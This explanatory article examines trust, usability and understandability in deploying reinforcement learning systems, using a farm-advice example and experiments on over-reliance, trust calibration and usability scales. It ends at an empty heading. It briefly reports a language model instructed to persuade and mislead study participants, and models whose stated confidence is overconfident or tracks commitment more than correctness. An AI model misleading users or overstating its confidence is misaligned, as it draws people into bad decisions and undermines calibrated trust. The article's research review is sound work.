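# Trust, usability and understandability in the safe deployment of reinforcement learning systems

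## What are the three pillars, and where does the idea come from?

Researchers in human-AI interaction use trust, usability and understandability to judge whether people can work well with an AI system. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with the system in a particular setting. Understandability is how well a person can tell from what the system shows them what it will do and why.

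*Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls trust, usability and understandability the three pillars of human-AI interaction. The survey, written mostly by researchers at the University of Iowa, applies them to reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Engineers have tried RL on robots, power grids, drug dosing and stock trading, and developers of large language models use it to fit a model's answers to human preferences. The survey argues that good performance alone does not make an RL system ready for use. People must also trust it to the right degree, be able to work with it, and understand what it does.

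### An RL system on a farm

Suppose an RL system advises a farmer when to fertilise a maize field. The software that produces the advice is the agent, and the field, the crop and the weather are its environment. The environment's state each week includes the nitrogen and moisture in the soil and the height of the maize. The agent picks an action, either "fertilise" or "wait". The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores how things are going, such as income minus costs. Anything the reward leaves out, such as nitrate washing into a stream, has no influence on what the agent learns. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and the purpose of training is to find a good one.

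Fertiliser costs money now and pays off at harvest, so the agent cannot simply chase this week's reward. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, which Xiao and colleagues define by a sum equivalent to this one:

U(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + … | s₀ = s ]

Here s is the agent's starting state, R(s₁) is the reward for the state one step later, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come.

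An invented example shows how γ can change the agent's advice. Suppose fertiliser costs 20, due after one week, and the harvest after ten weeks brings in 100 with fertiliser or 60 without. With γ at 0.95, fertilising is worth −19 plus 59.9, or about 41, and waiting is worth about 36, so the agent should advise fertilising. With γ at 0.9, the values drop to about 17 and 21, so it should advise waiting, even though the field, prices and weather are the same. A developer chose γ, probably long before the farmer opened the app, and the farmer couldn't tell from the word "wait" that the advice depended on that choice.

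The 41 and the 36 are Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only needs to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic method, learns these values from experience, without a theory of how maize grows. After each action, the agent adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that total. For a small problem, the estimates fit in a table that a person could read, with one cell for each pair of state and action. A real field has far too many states for this, so developers replace the table with a deep neural network that can estimate Q-values for states the agent has never encountered. This lets the agent handle the field, but people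 can no longer look up the reasons for its choices.

Another difficulty is that the agent does not have the true state. Nobody measures the nitrogen under every row every week, so the agent has to work from rainfall records, a soil test from April and perhaps a satellite image. RL researchers call such an environment partially observable. The agent can maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state the field might be in, and use a model of the field to update it after every observation. Alternatively, it can do without the model and base its policy on a series of recent observations instead of only the latest one. In both cases, two weeks with identical readings may lead to different advice because the weeks before them differed. A farmer who sees only the current readings will find that hard to follow and may well think the system is faulty.

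### How the survey defines the pillars

Xiao and colleagues define trust broadly, as people's willingness to accept and rely on an AI system's suggestions or decisions, and to share tasks and information with it. They regard it as a failure when people trust a useful system too little to use it, or trust a system so much that they follow it when it is wrong.

Usability, in their account, extends the familiar idea that users should reach their goals with little friction or mental strain. A system that works alongside a person should also adapt to that person, changing its advice, behaviour or degree of independence as the user's needs change. On this view, the farm adviser needs more than large buttons and clear text to be usable. It should also learn that this farmer cannot get a tractor onto the lower field after rain.

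They treat understandability as another name for explainability, a system's ability to communicate the reasons for a decision in terms that mean something to people. The two are closely related, but a system can have one without the other. An adviser might count as explainable because it attaches a chart of feature weights to every recommendation, while the farmer still has no idea what it will recommend next week. A very simple rule may be understandable without any explanation.

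The survey also links the pillars. Xiao and colleagues write that better understandability and usability tend to raise trust, and that trust in turn affects how people see the system's usability and its explanations. This second effect makes the first hard to test. If farmers who trust the adviser also rate it as clear and easy to use, the clarity may have produced the trust, or the trust may have produced the good ratings, and a questionnaire at the end of the season cannot show which. They also expect people who understand a system's reasoning to trust it more and to be better at questioning and overriding it. Both will happen when the reasoning is sound. But a farmer who discovers that the adviser does not use the forecast ought to trust it less, so a successful explanation can lower trust.

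### Five families of methods, and a table of ratings

The survey groups methods for involving people in RL into five families. In learning from human feedback, people score or compare the agent's behaviour, and the agent adjusts its policy accordingly. For example, an agronomist might mark last month's schedule as good or bad. In learning from human demonstrations, the agent starts from examples of skilled behaviour, such as a good grower's records over several seasons. In shared autonomy, a person and an agent control the same task, and the agent infers what the person wants and assists or corrects them. In human-in-the-loop querying, the agent asks a person questions during learning, ideally only where the answer will help most. Explainable RL methods give people reasons for the agent's choices.

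The families overlap. A query is often a request for feedback or for a demonstration, and Xiao and colleagues note that a single system commonly combines several families. They rate each family against each pillar as follows, with their reasons shortened.

| Family | Trust | Usability | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | High: aligns the system with human values | Moderate: adapts to people's workflows | Low: reasoning stays largely hidden |
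| Human demonstrations | Moderate: picks up reliable behaviour | High: examples are easy to provide | Moderate: behaviour shows patterns, reasoning may stay opaque |
| Shared autonomy | High: human guidance makes actions more reliable | High: assists without taking full control | Moderate: sharing control reveals part of the behaviour |
| Human-in-the-loop querying | High: human input keeps decisions reliable | High: people can guide the agent interactively | Moderate: questions reveal part of the reasoning |
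| Explainable RL | High: explanations make decisions more reliable | Moderate: acting on the insights takes some expertise | High: gives a clear rationale for actions |

These ratings are the authors' judgement. The survey gives a one-line reason for each, but no experiment comparing the five families and no scale separating "moderate" from "high". The ratings are also generous, with eight of the fifteen high, six moderate and only one low. Even the low rating, for human feedback on understandability, is doubtful because the survey's text describes human feedback as giving "partial support" there.

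A deeper fault is that nearly every reason in the trust column concerns how reliable the system will be or how well it matches human values. Those are reasons to think the system *trustworthy*, meaning fit for people to depend on for the task. Whether anybody will trust it is a separate matter, since a farmer could distrust an excellent adviser for years. The entry for explainable RL is the oddest, because an explanation produced after a decision doesn't change how reliable that decision was. It could help a person catch a bad decision or help a developer repair the policy, but then the improvement comes from what people do with the explanation, and the rating should depend on whether they do it. The table is useful for seeing what each family is for, but it is no basis for choosing one family over another for a system that people will rely on.

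### What the cited source supports

Xiao and colleagues write that recent research highlights trust, usability and understandability as the three fundamental pillars. They cite one paper for this, *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* by Naveed, Stevens and Robin-Kern (2024), which reviews how researchers test explanations on people. That subject is narrower than human-AI interaction as a whole, and the paper does not focus on RL.

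Naveed and colleagues first mention understandability, trust and usability together as examples of what is measured in studies where people without special expertise try out explanations on a simple task. They later report that earlier taxonomies mostly divide the measures into four categories: trust, usability, understandability, and the task performance of human and AI together. One of several examples they name is the taxonomy by Lopes and colleagues in *XAI Systems Evaluation* (2022). Their own review instead uses understandability, usability and integrity as its three main groups, and places trust under integrity with transparency and fairness.

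The citation therefore supports only a modest claim, that people who evaluate explanations often measure trust, usability and understandability. It does not establish that these are the three foundations of human-AI interaction, which would mean that they matter most and that the list is complete. Naveed and colleagues do not argue for this, and their method could hardly support it. They carried out a scoping review, a broad, exploratory search that followed references from paper to paper, and they acknowledge that it may have missed studies and that their own judgement shaped the selection. Such a review can show which measures researchers use, but researchers may measure something because a questionnaire for it exists rather than because it is important. The pillars look like Xiao and colleagues' own synthesis, and the citation supports them less strongly than they suggest.

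The survey gives less attention to task performance than its source does, and it leaves out fairness. Task performance was the fourth category in the older taxonomies. Naveed and colleagues include it under usability, where they ask whether people reach their goals with the system and how much time and effort they need. The survey's definition of usability still mentions effectiveness, but most of its discussion covers adaptation, workload and smooth collaboration. Smooth collaboration doesn't guarantee good performance, since a farmer can work smoothly with an adviser that loses money. The source puts fairness and trust under the same heading, but the survey keeps only trust as a pillar.

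Naveed and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They cite one earlier review in which only 5 per cent of papers on explainable AI included an empirical evaluation, and another in which 32 per cent had no evaluation, 59 per cent had an informal user study and 9 per cent had a thorough one with well-defined metrics. In their own sample, 69 per cent of studies tested a general explanation concept and 7 per cent tested explanations in a particular field of application. Most studies recruited stand-ins for the real users, often paid online workers, and many relied on questionnaires that the researchers had written for that study. Two reports of "higher trust" may therefore be based on quite different questions, put to people who would never use the system. These weaknesses don't make the three ideas wrong, but the measurements behind them are less firm than the word "pillar"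 suggests.

### What an official list includes

The list in the *AI Risk Management Framework* has a very different history. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed this voluntary framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Version 1.0, published in 2023, is still current, although NIST is revising it. According to NIST's website, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how this will affect the part on fairness.

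The NIST framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Of the three pillars, only understandability has a clear counterpart, in "explainable and interpretable" and partly in "transparent". Usability has no heading of its own. Trust is not on the list either, because the list describes what would make a system deserve it.

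The pillars leave out much of the rest, including robustness, fairness and accountability. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change. An adviser that learned from twenty ordinary years may give terrible advice in a drought, even if its screen is clear, its explanation is lucid and the farmer trusts it. The adviser may also be unfair, serving large farms well and small ones badly if large farms supplied most of the data. A smallholder who finds the app pleasant and its reasons plain has no way to notice. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for the advice when the crop fails. An explanation can help to establish what went wrong, but it does not determine whether the farmer, the vendor or the developer pays.

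Xiao and colleagues are aware of these matters. They open with discrimination, distributive justice and the point that responsibility must stay with the people who design and deploy an agent, because the agent cannot bear it. One of their case studies builds ethical rules into a robot's planning as hard constraints, a safeguard that belongs to none of the three pillars. They offer the pillars as pathways for addressing those same ethical problems, so it is hard to read them as only a description of the *interaction* between people and AI, with no claim to be a full checklist. In their closing call to move beyond isolated technical solutions, they also suggest that systems built on the three can become "reliable and ethical partners". Reliability and ethics need several things on NIST's list that the pillars leave out.

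The survey describes its pillars as largely supporting one another, but NIST expects its characteristics to conflict and tells organisations to balance the trade-offs. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or if it is secure and transparent but inaccurate. The farm adviser involves this choice, because the readable table of Q-values is too small for the field and the network that can handle the field is unreadable.

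### Trust is a different kind of thing

Usability and understandability describe how well a system fits its users. The same farming advice app may be clear to an agronomist and baffling to a farmer in her first season, so both qualities depend on the user as well as the software. A designer can improve them by changing the software or by training the users. Trust is a state of the user, and it can rise or fall even when the system doesn't change. For example, a farmer may trust the app more because a neighbour recommended it, or because good weather last summer gave everyone a good maize harvest.

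Trust can also rise for bad reasons that a designer controls. Naveed and colleagues discuss studies that measure how far an explanation persuades people to follow advice. One of those studies defines this persuasive power as independent of whether the explanation is correct, and Naveed and colleagues warn that it may lead people to believe a system is right when it is wrong. A developer who tried to maximise trust, as one might maximise ease of use, could do so with confident wording and a reassuring chart, which would make the farmer follow the advice more often without making the advice any better.

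## When is trust in an AI system well placed?

Suppose a farmer follows an app's bad advice to spread fertiliser because it came with a reassuring chart. Her trust in the app is an attitude, while her reliance on it is what she does, which here is spreading the fertiliser. Neither changes how trustworthy the app is, and she is mistaken about that. Her trust is well placed only when it matches the app's trustworthiness.

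Trust usually leads to reliance, but not always. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the link as non-linear, because people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. According to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people may even accept advice from a system they have reservations about. For example, a farmer who is short of time may follow an app's recommendations despite thinking poorly of it. Someone who does trust the app may still ignore it because he trusts his own judgement more.

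### What people judge when they trust

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that people judge three qualities when deciding whom to trust. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, benevolence is good will towards the person who is trusting, and integrity means keeping to principles that person accepts. An agronomist who knows maize well may still fail on benevolence if he earns a commission on fertiliser.

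Ability is easy to apply to software, but benevolence and integrity are awkward, because a policy that maximises reward has no good will and no principles. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the human factors researchers Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replaced the three personal qualities with performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). In an RL system, the reward specifies much of the purpose. If the developer left nitrate run-off out of the reward, a farmer who cares about the stream has a reason to distrust the adviser, even if its advice produces good yields.

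Some philosophers would call this reliance rather than trust. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that failed trust leaves people feeling betrayed, while failed reliance only disappoints them. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, a farmer relies on an app as she relies on a tractor, and she can trust only the people behind it. Xiao and colleagues accept a premise of this argument when they write that intelligent agents have no intent or empathy.

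The usual reply is that Lee and See's definition of trust requires only that something is at stake and that the outcome is uncertain. People do form this attitude towards machines, and it influences what they do, which is enough to justify studying trust in software as a fact about its users. But the objection still has some force. If a farmer wonders whether the adviser is recommending fertiliser for somebody else's benefit, her doubt is about the vendor, and testing the adviser's accuracy won't settle it.

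### Misuse, disuse and calibration

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two ways in which people misjudge how much to trust automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Misuse here involves no bad intent. A farmer misuses an advisory app if she stops looking at her soil and follows the app through a drought unlike anything in its training. Disuse often begins with false alarms, as when she ignores a frost warning because the last three were needless. The paper also describes abuse, the fault of designers and managers who automate a job without considering the people who must work with the result. This third term matters because "misuse" and "disuse" seem to blame the user, who may be reacting sensibly to a badly designed system.

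Lee and See's goal is calibration, a match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes when capability changes, and specificity, meaning that it applies to particular functions and occasions. If the app is right four times in five and a farmer believes this, her trust matches its average accuracy. But knowing the average does not help her much on a given day if she cannot tell when the app is right.

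### Two users who follow equally often

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Over-reliance is the share of the 20 wrong answers that a user follows, and under-reliance is the share of the 80 right answers that the user rejects. The table compares three invented users.

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Times followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
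|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 90 | 70% | 5% | 82 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 0% | 90 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80 | 100% | 25% | 60 |

How often users follow a system does not measure how well calibrated their trust is. Users A and B both follow 90 of the system's 100 answers, but the ten that B rejects are all wrong, while four of the ten that A rejects are right. User C follows 80 answers, the same number that the system gets right, but these include every wrong answer, so C would have done better by accepting everything.

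The two error rates also need careful reading. A person who always follows the system has an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent and gets 80 of 100 decisions right. If she would get only 60 right on her own and cannot spot the bad advice, always following the system is the best she can do. Her over-reliance still does harm in 20 cases. The remedy is to give her better evidence about each case, because telling her to be more sceptical would only make her reject good advice along with the bad.

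### Asking people and watching them

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour. With a questionnaire, people report their trust directly, but answering it interrupts their work. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider such measures too intrusive for real applications. Behavioural measures include how often people accept advice, hand a task to the machine or check its answers. They are easier to collect during work, but they record reliance, which may have causes other than trust. Agreement with the system is a poor measure because the person may have reached the same answer without its advice. A better design records the person's answer before they see the advice and again afterwards.

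In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), participants' reported trust was broadly consistent with how often they followed the advice. What people report and what they do can also conflict, as in one of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 128 students discussed five quiz questions with a language model and received no feedback on the answers. On the last question, students whose model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations adopted its answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for students whose model had been right in all four. In the questionnaire afterwards, however, the students with the bad model showed some awareness that it was unreliable, rating the frequency of its errors at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0 for the other group.

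A company that surveys its users after launch could therefore find that they report healthy scepticism but accept nearly all of the system's recommendations. Their behaviour matters more for safety, because a wrong recommendation causes harm when someone acts on it.

### A label and a warning

Xiao and colleagues support their account of over-trust with an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, *Trust and Reliance on AI* (2024). They report that simply labelling advice as AI-generated led people to over-rely on it. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an earlier conference abstract, describes the planned experiment. Participants play an online investment game for money, changing partners every round. One player either keeps a sum or gives it all to a partner. If the partner receives it, the experimenters triple the sum, and the partner either keeps everything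 or returns half. In one round, the first player receives a recommendation based on the new partner's earlier choices, labelled as coming from an expert or an AI. A control group receives no advice. The researchers treat following advice against one's own intuition as the sign of over-trust.

According to a summary by Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, participants followed advice labelled as ChatGPT's more often than human advice, even against their own judgement, and preferred it to an expert's. A label can therefore change behaviour when people have no evidence that the AI is the better adviser. But the game doesn't produce an over-reliance rate like those in the table above. As the researchers point out, nobody can know beforehand what the partner will do, so advice that contradicts a player's intuition may still be good.

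The label effect may also be fragile. Voorter ran a simplified version of the game with 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, who received some advice under ChatGPT's name and some under another participant's. They followed both about equally often (p = 0.55). The study is a bachelor's thesis with fewer participants than Voorter had calculated were necessary, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it is still a reason not to treat the effect as settled.

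Okamura and Yamada tried to correct people's over-trust while they worked. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and at each checkpoint either let the drone look for potholes or inspected the photograph themselves. In fine weather the automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and the inspection's accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which an on-screen indicator showed. In four groups, participants who kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm received a cue. Depending on the group, this was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue.

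Of the 194 participants, 116 completed enough checkpoints for the analysis. In the group without a cue, manual inspections rose from 15 per cent in fine weather to 22 per cent in the storm, an increase that could be due to chance, even though the indicator was visible throughout. In the group with the written message, they rose from 17 to 63 per cent. This group was also significantly better than the group without a cue at telling damaged road from sound road during the storm. Its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

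The result is encouraging but narrower than Xiao and colleagues suggest. They describe a system that responds to over-trust and under-trust with alerts or explanations, but the experiment tested only over-trust, and none of its cues gave an explanation. The written message was also itself advice, so participants may have obeyed the message instead of the drone without learning when the drone was reliable. Their choices after a return to fine weather might have shown whether they had learned this, but the analysed checkpoints end during the storm.

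Okamura and Yamada's definition of over-trust is perhaps more useful than the cues. A user over-trusts a machine when she thinks it is better at the task than she is, but it is actually worse. By this definition, a person who always follows a system with better judgement than her own is not over-trusting it. To apply the definition, however, the software must determine whether the user or the machine is currently better at the task. The experimenters arranged the storm, so they could assume that people would do better than the drone. People did, and about 86 per cent of manual inspections were correct. A deployed system would have to estimate both the user's ability and its own, possibly in conditions that nobody had tested.

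### Calibrating trust in language models

The other experiments by Jones and colleagues test what helps people adjust their trust in a language model. In the first, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, which argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned it. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. On the final question, 95 per cent adopted the model's answer if it had been right all four previous times, and 61 per cent if it had been wrong all four times. Reliance began high and fell when the students learned of errors, but most still followed a model that had been wrong every time.

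In a larger experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback in their earlier conversations with the model. On the last question, the model argued for a wrong answer after the student had already answered correctly with great confidence. Among students who had received feedback, 67 per cent gave up their correct answer if the model had always been right before, compared with 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

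Jones and colleagues conclude that people can calibrate their trust if they receive feedback, and the gap between 67 and 21 per cent supports this for trust in the model's general record. But the model was wrong on that last question, so every student who changed an answer was over-relying. Of the students who had learned that the model was good, 67 per cent followed it into the error, compared with 38 per cent of those who had learned nothing about it. After seeing four correct answers, students trusted the model more but had not learned to recognise the fifth case as different. Trust has to match the model's reliability in the case at hand, and a track record alone is not enough to judge that.

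The conversation itself also influenced students. In the same experiment, they gave up their correct answer in 42 per cent of cases after a conversation and in 17 per cent after a hint that named an answer without arguing for it. In a fourth experiment, participants relied more on language models than on human advisers (83 against 65 per cent), but the human advisers argued in their own words, so the gap may reflect the models' better arguments as much as greater trust in AI. The first three experiments involved psychology students and a model instructed to persuade, and to mislead if necessary. Their results show how badly calibration can fail, but ordinary users asking ordinary questions may do better.

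People also sometimes rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants reached 49.8 per cent accuracy after seeing answers from an AI whose stated accuracy was about 76 per cent. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. The more confident participants were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting recommendation.

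### Does stated confidence help?

Xiao and colleagues expect users to adjust their trust better when a system communicates its uncertainty. This requires that the stated confidence help predict whether the answer is correct, and that people use it well. Recent experiments cast doubt on both conditions.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four language models answer questions, report their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Reported confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models also become more overconfident as questions get harder, because they lower their confidence too little. Reported confidence is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where users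 most need it.

Newer models may be better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one of them by 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leaders in July, was off by 0.1 points. However, this is one narrow task, and the figure compares average confidence with average accuracy. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and claims 80 per cent confidence in every answer would score perfectly on this measure, but its confidence would not help users tell which answers are wrong.

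Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how people use information about a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 online participants eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from a model, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word according to how uncertain the model was. None of the displays significantly improved participants' accuracy, which was 66 per cent without uncertainty information and between 62 and 65 per cent with it.

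The displays did change behaviour. With shaded words, agreement with the model rose from about 83 to 89 per cent when it was right and from 52 to 57 per cent when it was wrong, and participants were no better at telling the two cases apart. Participants who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked on the model's source links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw no scores, and made fewer web searches. They may have treated the detailed scores as a substitute for checking. Reported confidence in the model's answers hardly differed between groups, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have revealed the drop in checking. The model was small and not recent, and the scores were often overconfident, so better scores might produce better results.

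A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for evidence that its answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using it to decide which answers to check, and warns that equivalent ways of asking a model for its confidence can produce different scores. Interventions that respond to the user's current level of trust look more promising. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance. Like Okamura and Yamada's cues, trust-based interventions depend on detecting misplaced trust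 at the right moment.

### Why an RL agent is a hard case

An experimenter can reveal the correct answer to a quiz question in seconds, but an RL agent takes a long series of connected actions, and the result may come weeks later. If the farm adviser recommends waiting in May and the harvest is poor in September, the farmer has only one outcome to judge a whole season of decisions by, and hail, pests or her own mistakes may also have contributed to it. Jones and colleagues found that people learned little about an adviser's reliability without prompt feedback, and a farmer gets hardly any. Early results may even mislead her, because fertilising looks like a loss at first and waiting looks like a saving, even when fertilising was the better decision.

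The agent's reliability also varies with the state. Suppose the adviser is right in 80 of 100 weeks. It is right in 72 of the 75 ordinary weeks (96 per cent), but in only 8 of the 25 weeks after heavy rain (32 per cent). A farmer who always expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time trusts it too little in ordinary weeks and too much after heavy rain. If she would be right 60 per cent of the time on her own in wet weeks, she would make 87 good decisions instead of 80 by following the adviser in ordinary weeks and deciding for herself after rain. To do this, she has to know that the adviser is less reliable after heavy rain. When a neural network has learned the policy, the states in which it is unreliable may be much harder to identify.

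The agent's Q-values do not solve this because they estimate future reward, not the probability that an action is right. A developer who displayed them as confidence scores would mislead the farmer. Q-learning also tends to overestimate these values, because it repeatedly picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often the one with the largest upward error.

Conditions in use may also differ from those in training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe how an agent can go wrong when its observations are faulty, when a machine carries out its actions imperfectly, or when the environment responds differently from the simulator. In each case, the agent's training record is a poor guide to how it will perform in the week ahead. A farmer who overrides the adviser may also take the field into a state that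 the adviser's own policy would rarely have reached, so its next recommendation rests on little experience. If the agent keeps learning after release, last season's record was produced by a different policy from the one now in use.

A fair test of a farmer's trust would therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately for different kinds of state, with enough wrong advice in each for the results to be meaningful. This is hardest for droughts and floods, where the agent has had the least training and the farmer has the fewest past results to judge it by.

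## What makes a learning system usable?

A farmer may trust an advisory system as much as she should and still stop using it because entering the soil readings takes her an hour every Sunday. Her problem is usability. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines usability as effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for specified users, goals and context of use. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it in force.

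### The parts of the definition

ISO's specified users include the people who operate a system, those who use its output and those who maintain it. For the farm adviser app, these are the farmer, the contractor who drives the spreader and the technician who replaces the soil sensors. The app may suit the farmer but give the contractor a map that he cannot load into his tractor.

A goal is an intended outcome, and whether a system is judged usable can depend on which goal the evaluator chooses. An adviser that gives terrible crop recommendations every week succeeds if the goal is to get a weekly recommendation, but fails if the goal is a profitable crop. The first goal is much quicker to test, so a hurried evaluator will be tempted to choose it.

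The context of use covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings, including the organisation they work in. A screen that is clear in an office may be unreadable in a wet field. ISO therefore treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly says it is not an attribute of the product. A good test result with agronomists in a dry spring does not show that the software is usable for smallholders in a flood.

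Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort, money and materials spent on them. Satisfaction is how far users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. The three can conflict. A coding agent that asks permission before every command may prevent damage, but it uses up the user's time and patience.

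ISO lists avoidance of harm as an outcome separate from usability, and the harm may fall on people who never use the system. An advisory system that helps a farmer grow more maize with little effort could therefore be highly usable for her even if following its advice pollutes her neighbours' stream with nitrate.

### Scoring usability and workload

Evaluators often measure usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed and describes in *SUS* (1995). Immediately after trying a system, users rate their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable and earn the rating minus 1, while the even-numbered ones are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the rating. The evaluator adds up the points and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. The table shows Brooke's worked example, with the statements shortened.

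| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 5 | 4 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 4 | 1 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 2 | 1 |
| 4. I would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions are well integrated | 2 | 1 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 2 | 1 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 4 | 1 |
| 9. I felt very confident using it | 5 | 4 |
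| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

The score is 22 × 2.5 = 55. Brooke warns against interpreting single items, but his example shows that one score can combine very mixed opinions. This user found the system cumbersome and needlessly complex, yet felt very confident using it and wanted to use it often.

Brooke chose the scale's ten statements from a pool of 50 after 20 colleagues had rated two systems, one easy and one almost impossible to use. HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, scores the scale at only 23 per cent on a checklist of good practice, partly because the original publication reported no test of reliability or validity. That score concerns how Brooke documented the scale, and later research may have supplied what was missing.

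The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, and researchers have since used it in cockpits, control rooms and laboratories. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also compare the factors in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The final score is an average of the ratings, weighted by how often the user chose each factor.

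### A pleasant system with wrong answers

Neither scale measures whether the system's answers are right. Suppose two farm advisory systems have the same screens, wording and speed, but one learned from local records and the other from records of a much wetter region. In the first month, a farmer might give both a SUS score of 90. The system trained on the wetter region would even score higher for making her feel confident, because the ninth SUS statement is about confidence. NASA-TLX includes performance, but the farmer rates her own performance, and in May she does not know how the harvest will turn out.

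A low workload score can be a warning sign, because following advice without checking it takes little effort. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw uncertainty scores for each step of a model's reasoning checked its sources less often. Checking less could lower their scores on a workload questionnaire, which would look like an improvement.

Research on ordinary software also gives little reason to treat satisfaction as a measure of accuracy. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) used raw data from 73 studies and found a correlation of only 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction, which means that one measure accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Users' impressions also generally did not track objective measures of the same thing, such as how long a task took.

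Other studies have found a closer connection between objective and subjective measures of usability. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found evidence of a general usability factor underlying both. An earlier analysis by Nielsen and Levy, which Hornbæk and Law discuss, found that in about three-quarters of 57 studies users preferred the system with which they performed better. The findings can be reconciled, because people may usually prefer the better of two systems even if one person's satisfaction is little evidence of whether she got a particular task right. The connection is probably weaker still for a system that advises farmers, because a farmer has to wait until September to see whether the advice worked, whereas a typist can see a misspelt word at once. Evaluators therefore have to check the advice against expert judgement or eventual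 results, and report that alongside the questionnaires.

### Guidelines for systems that change

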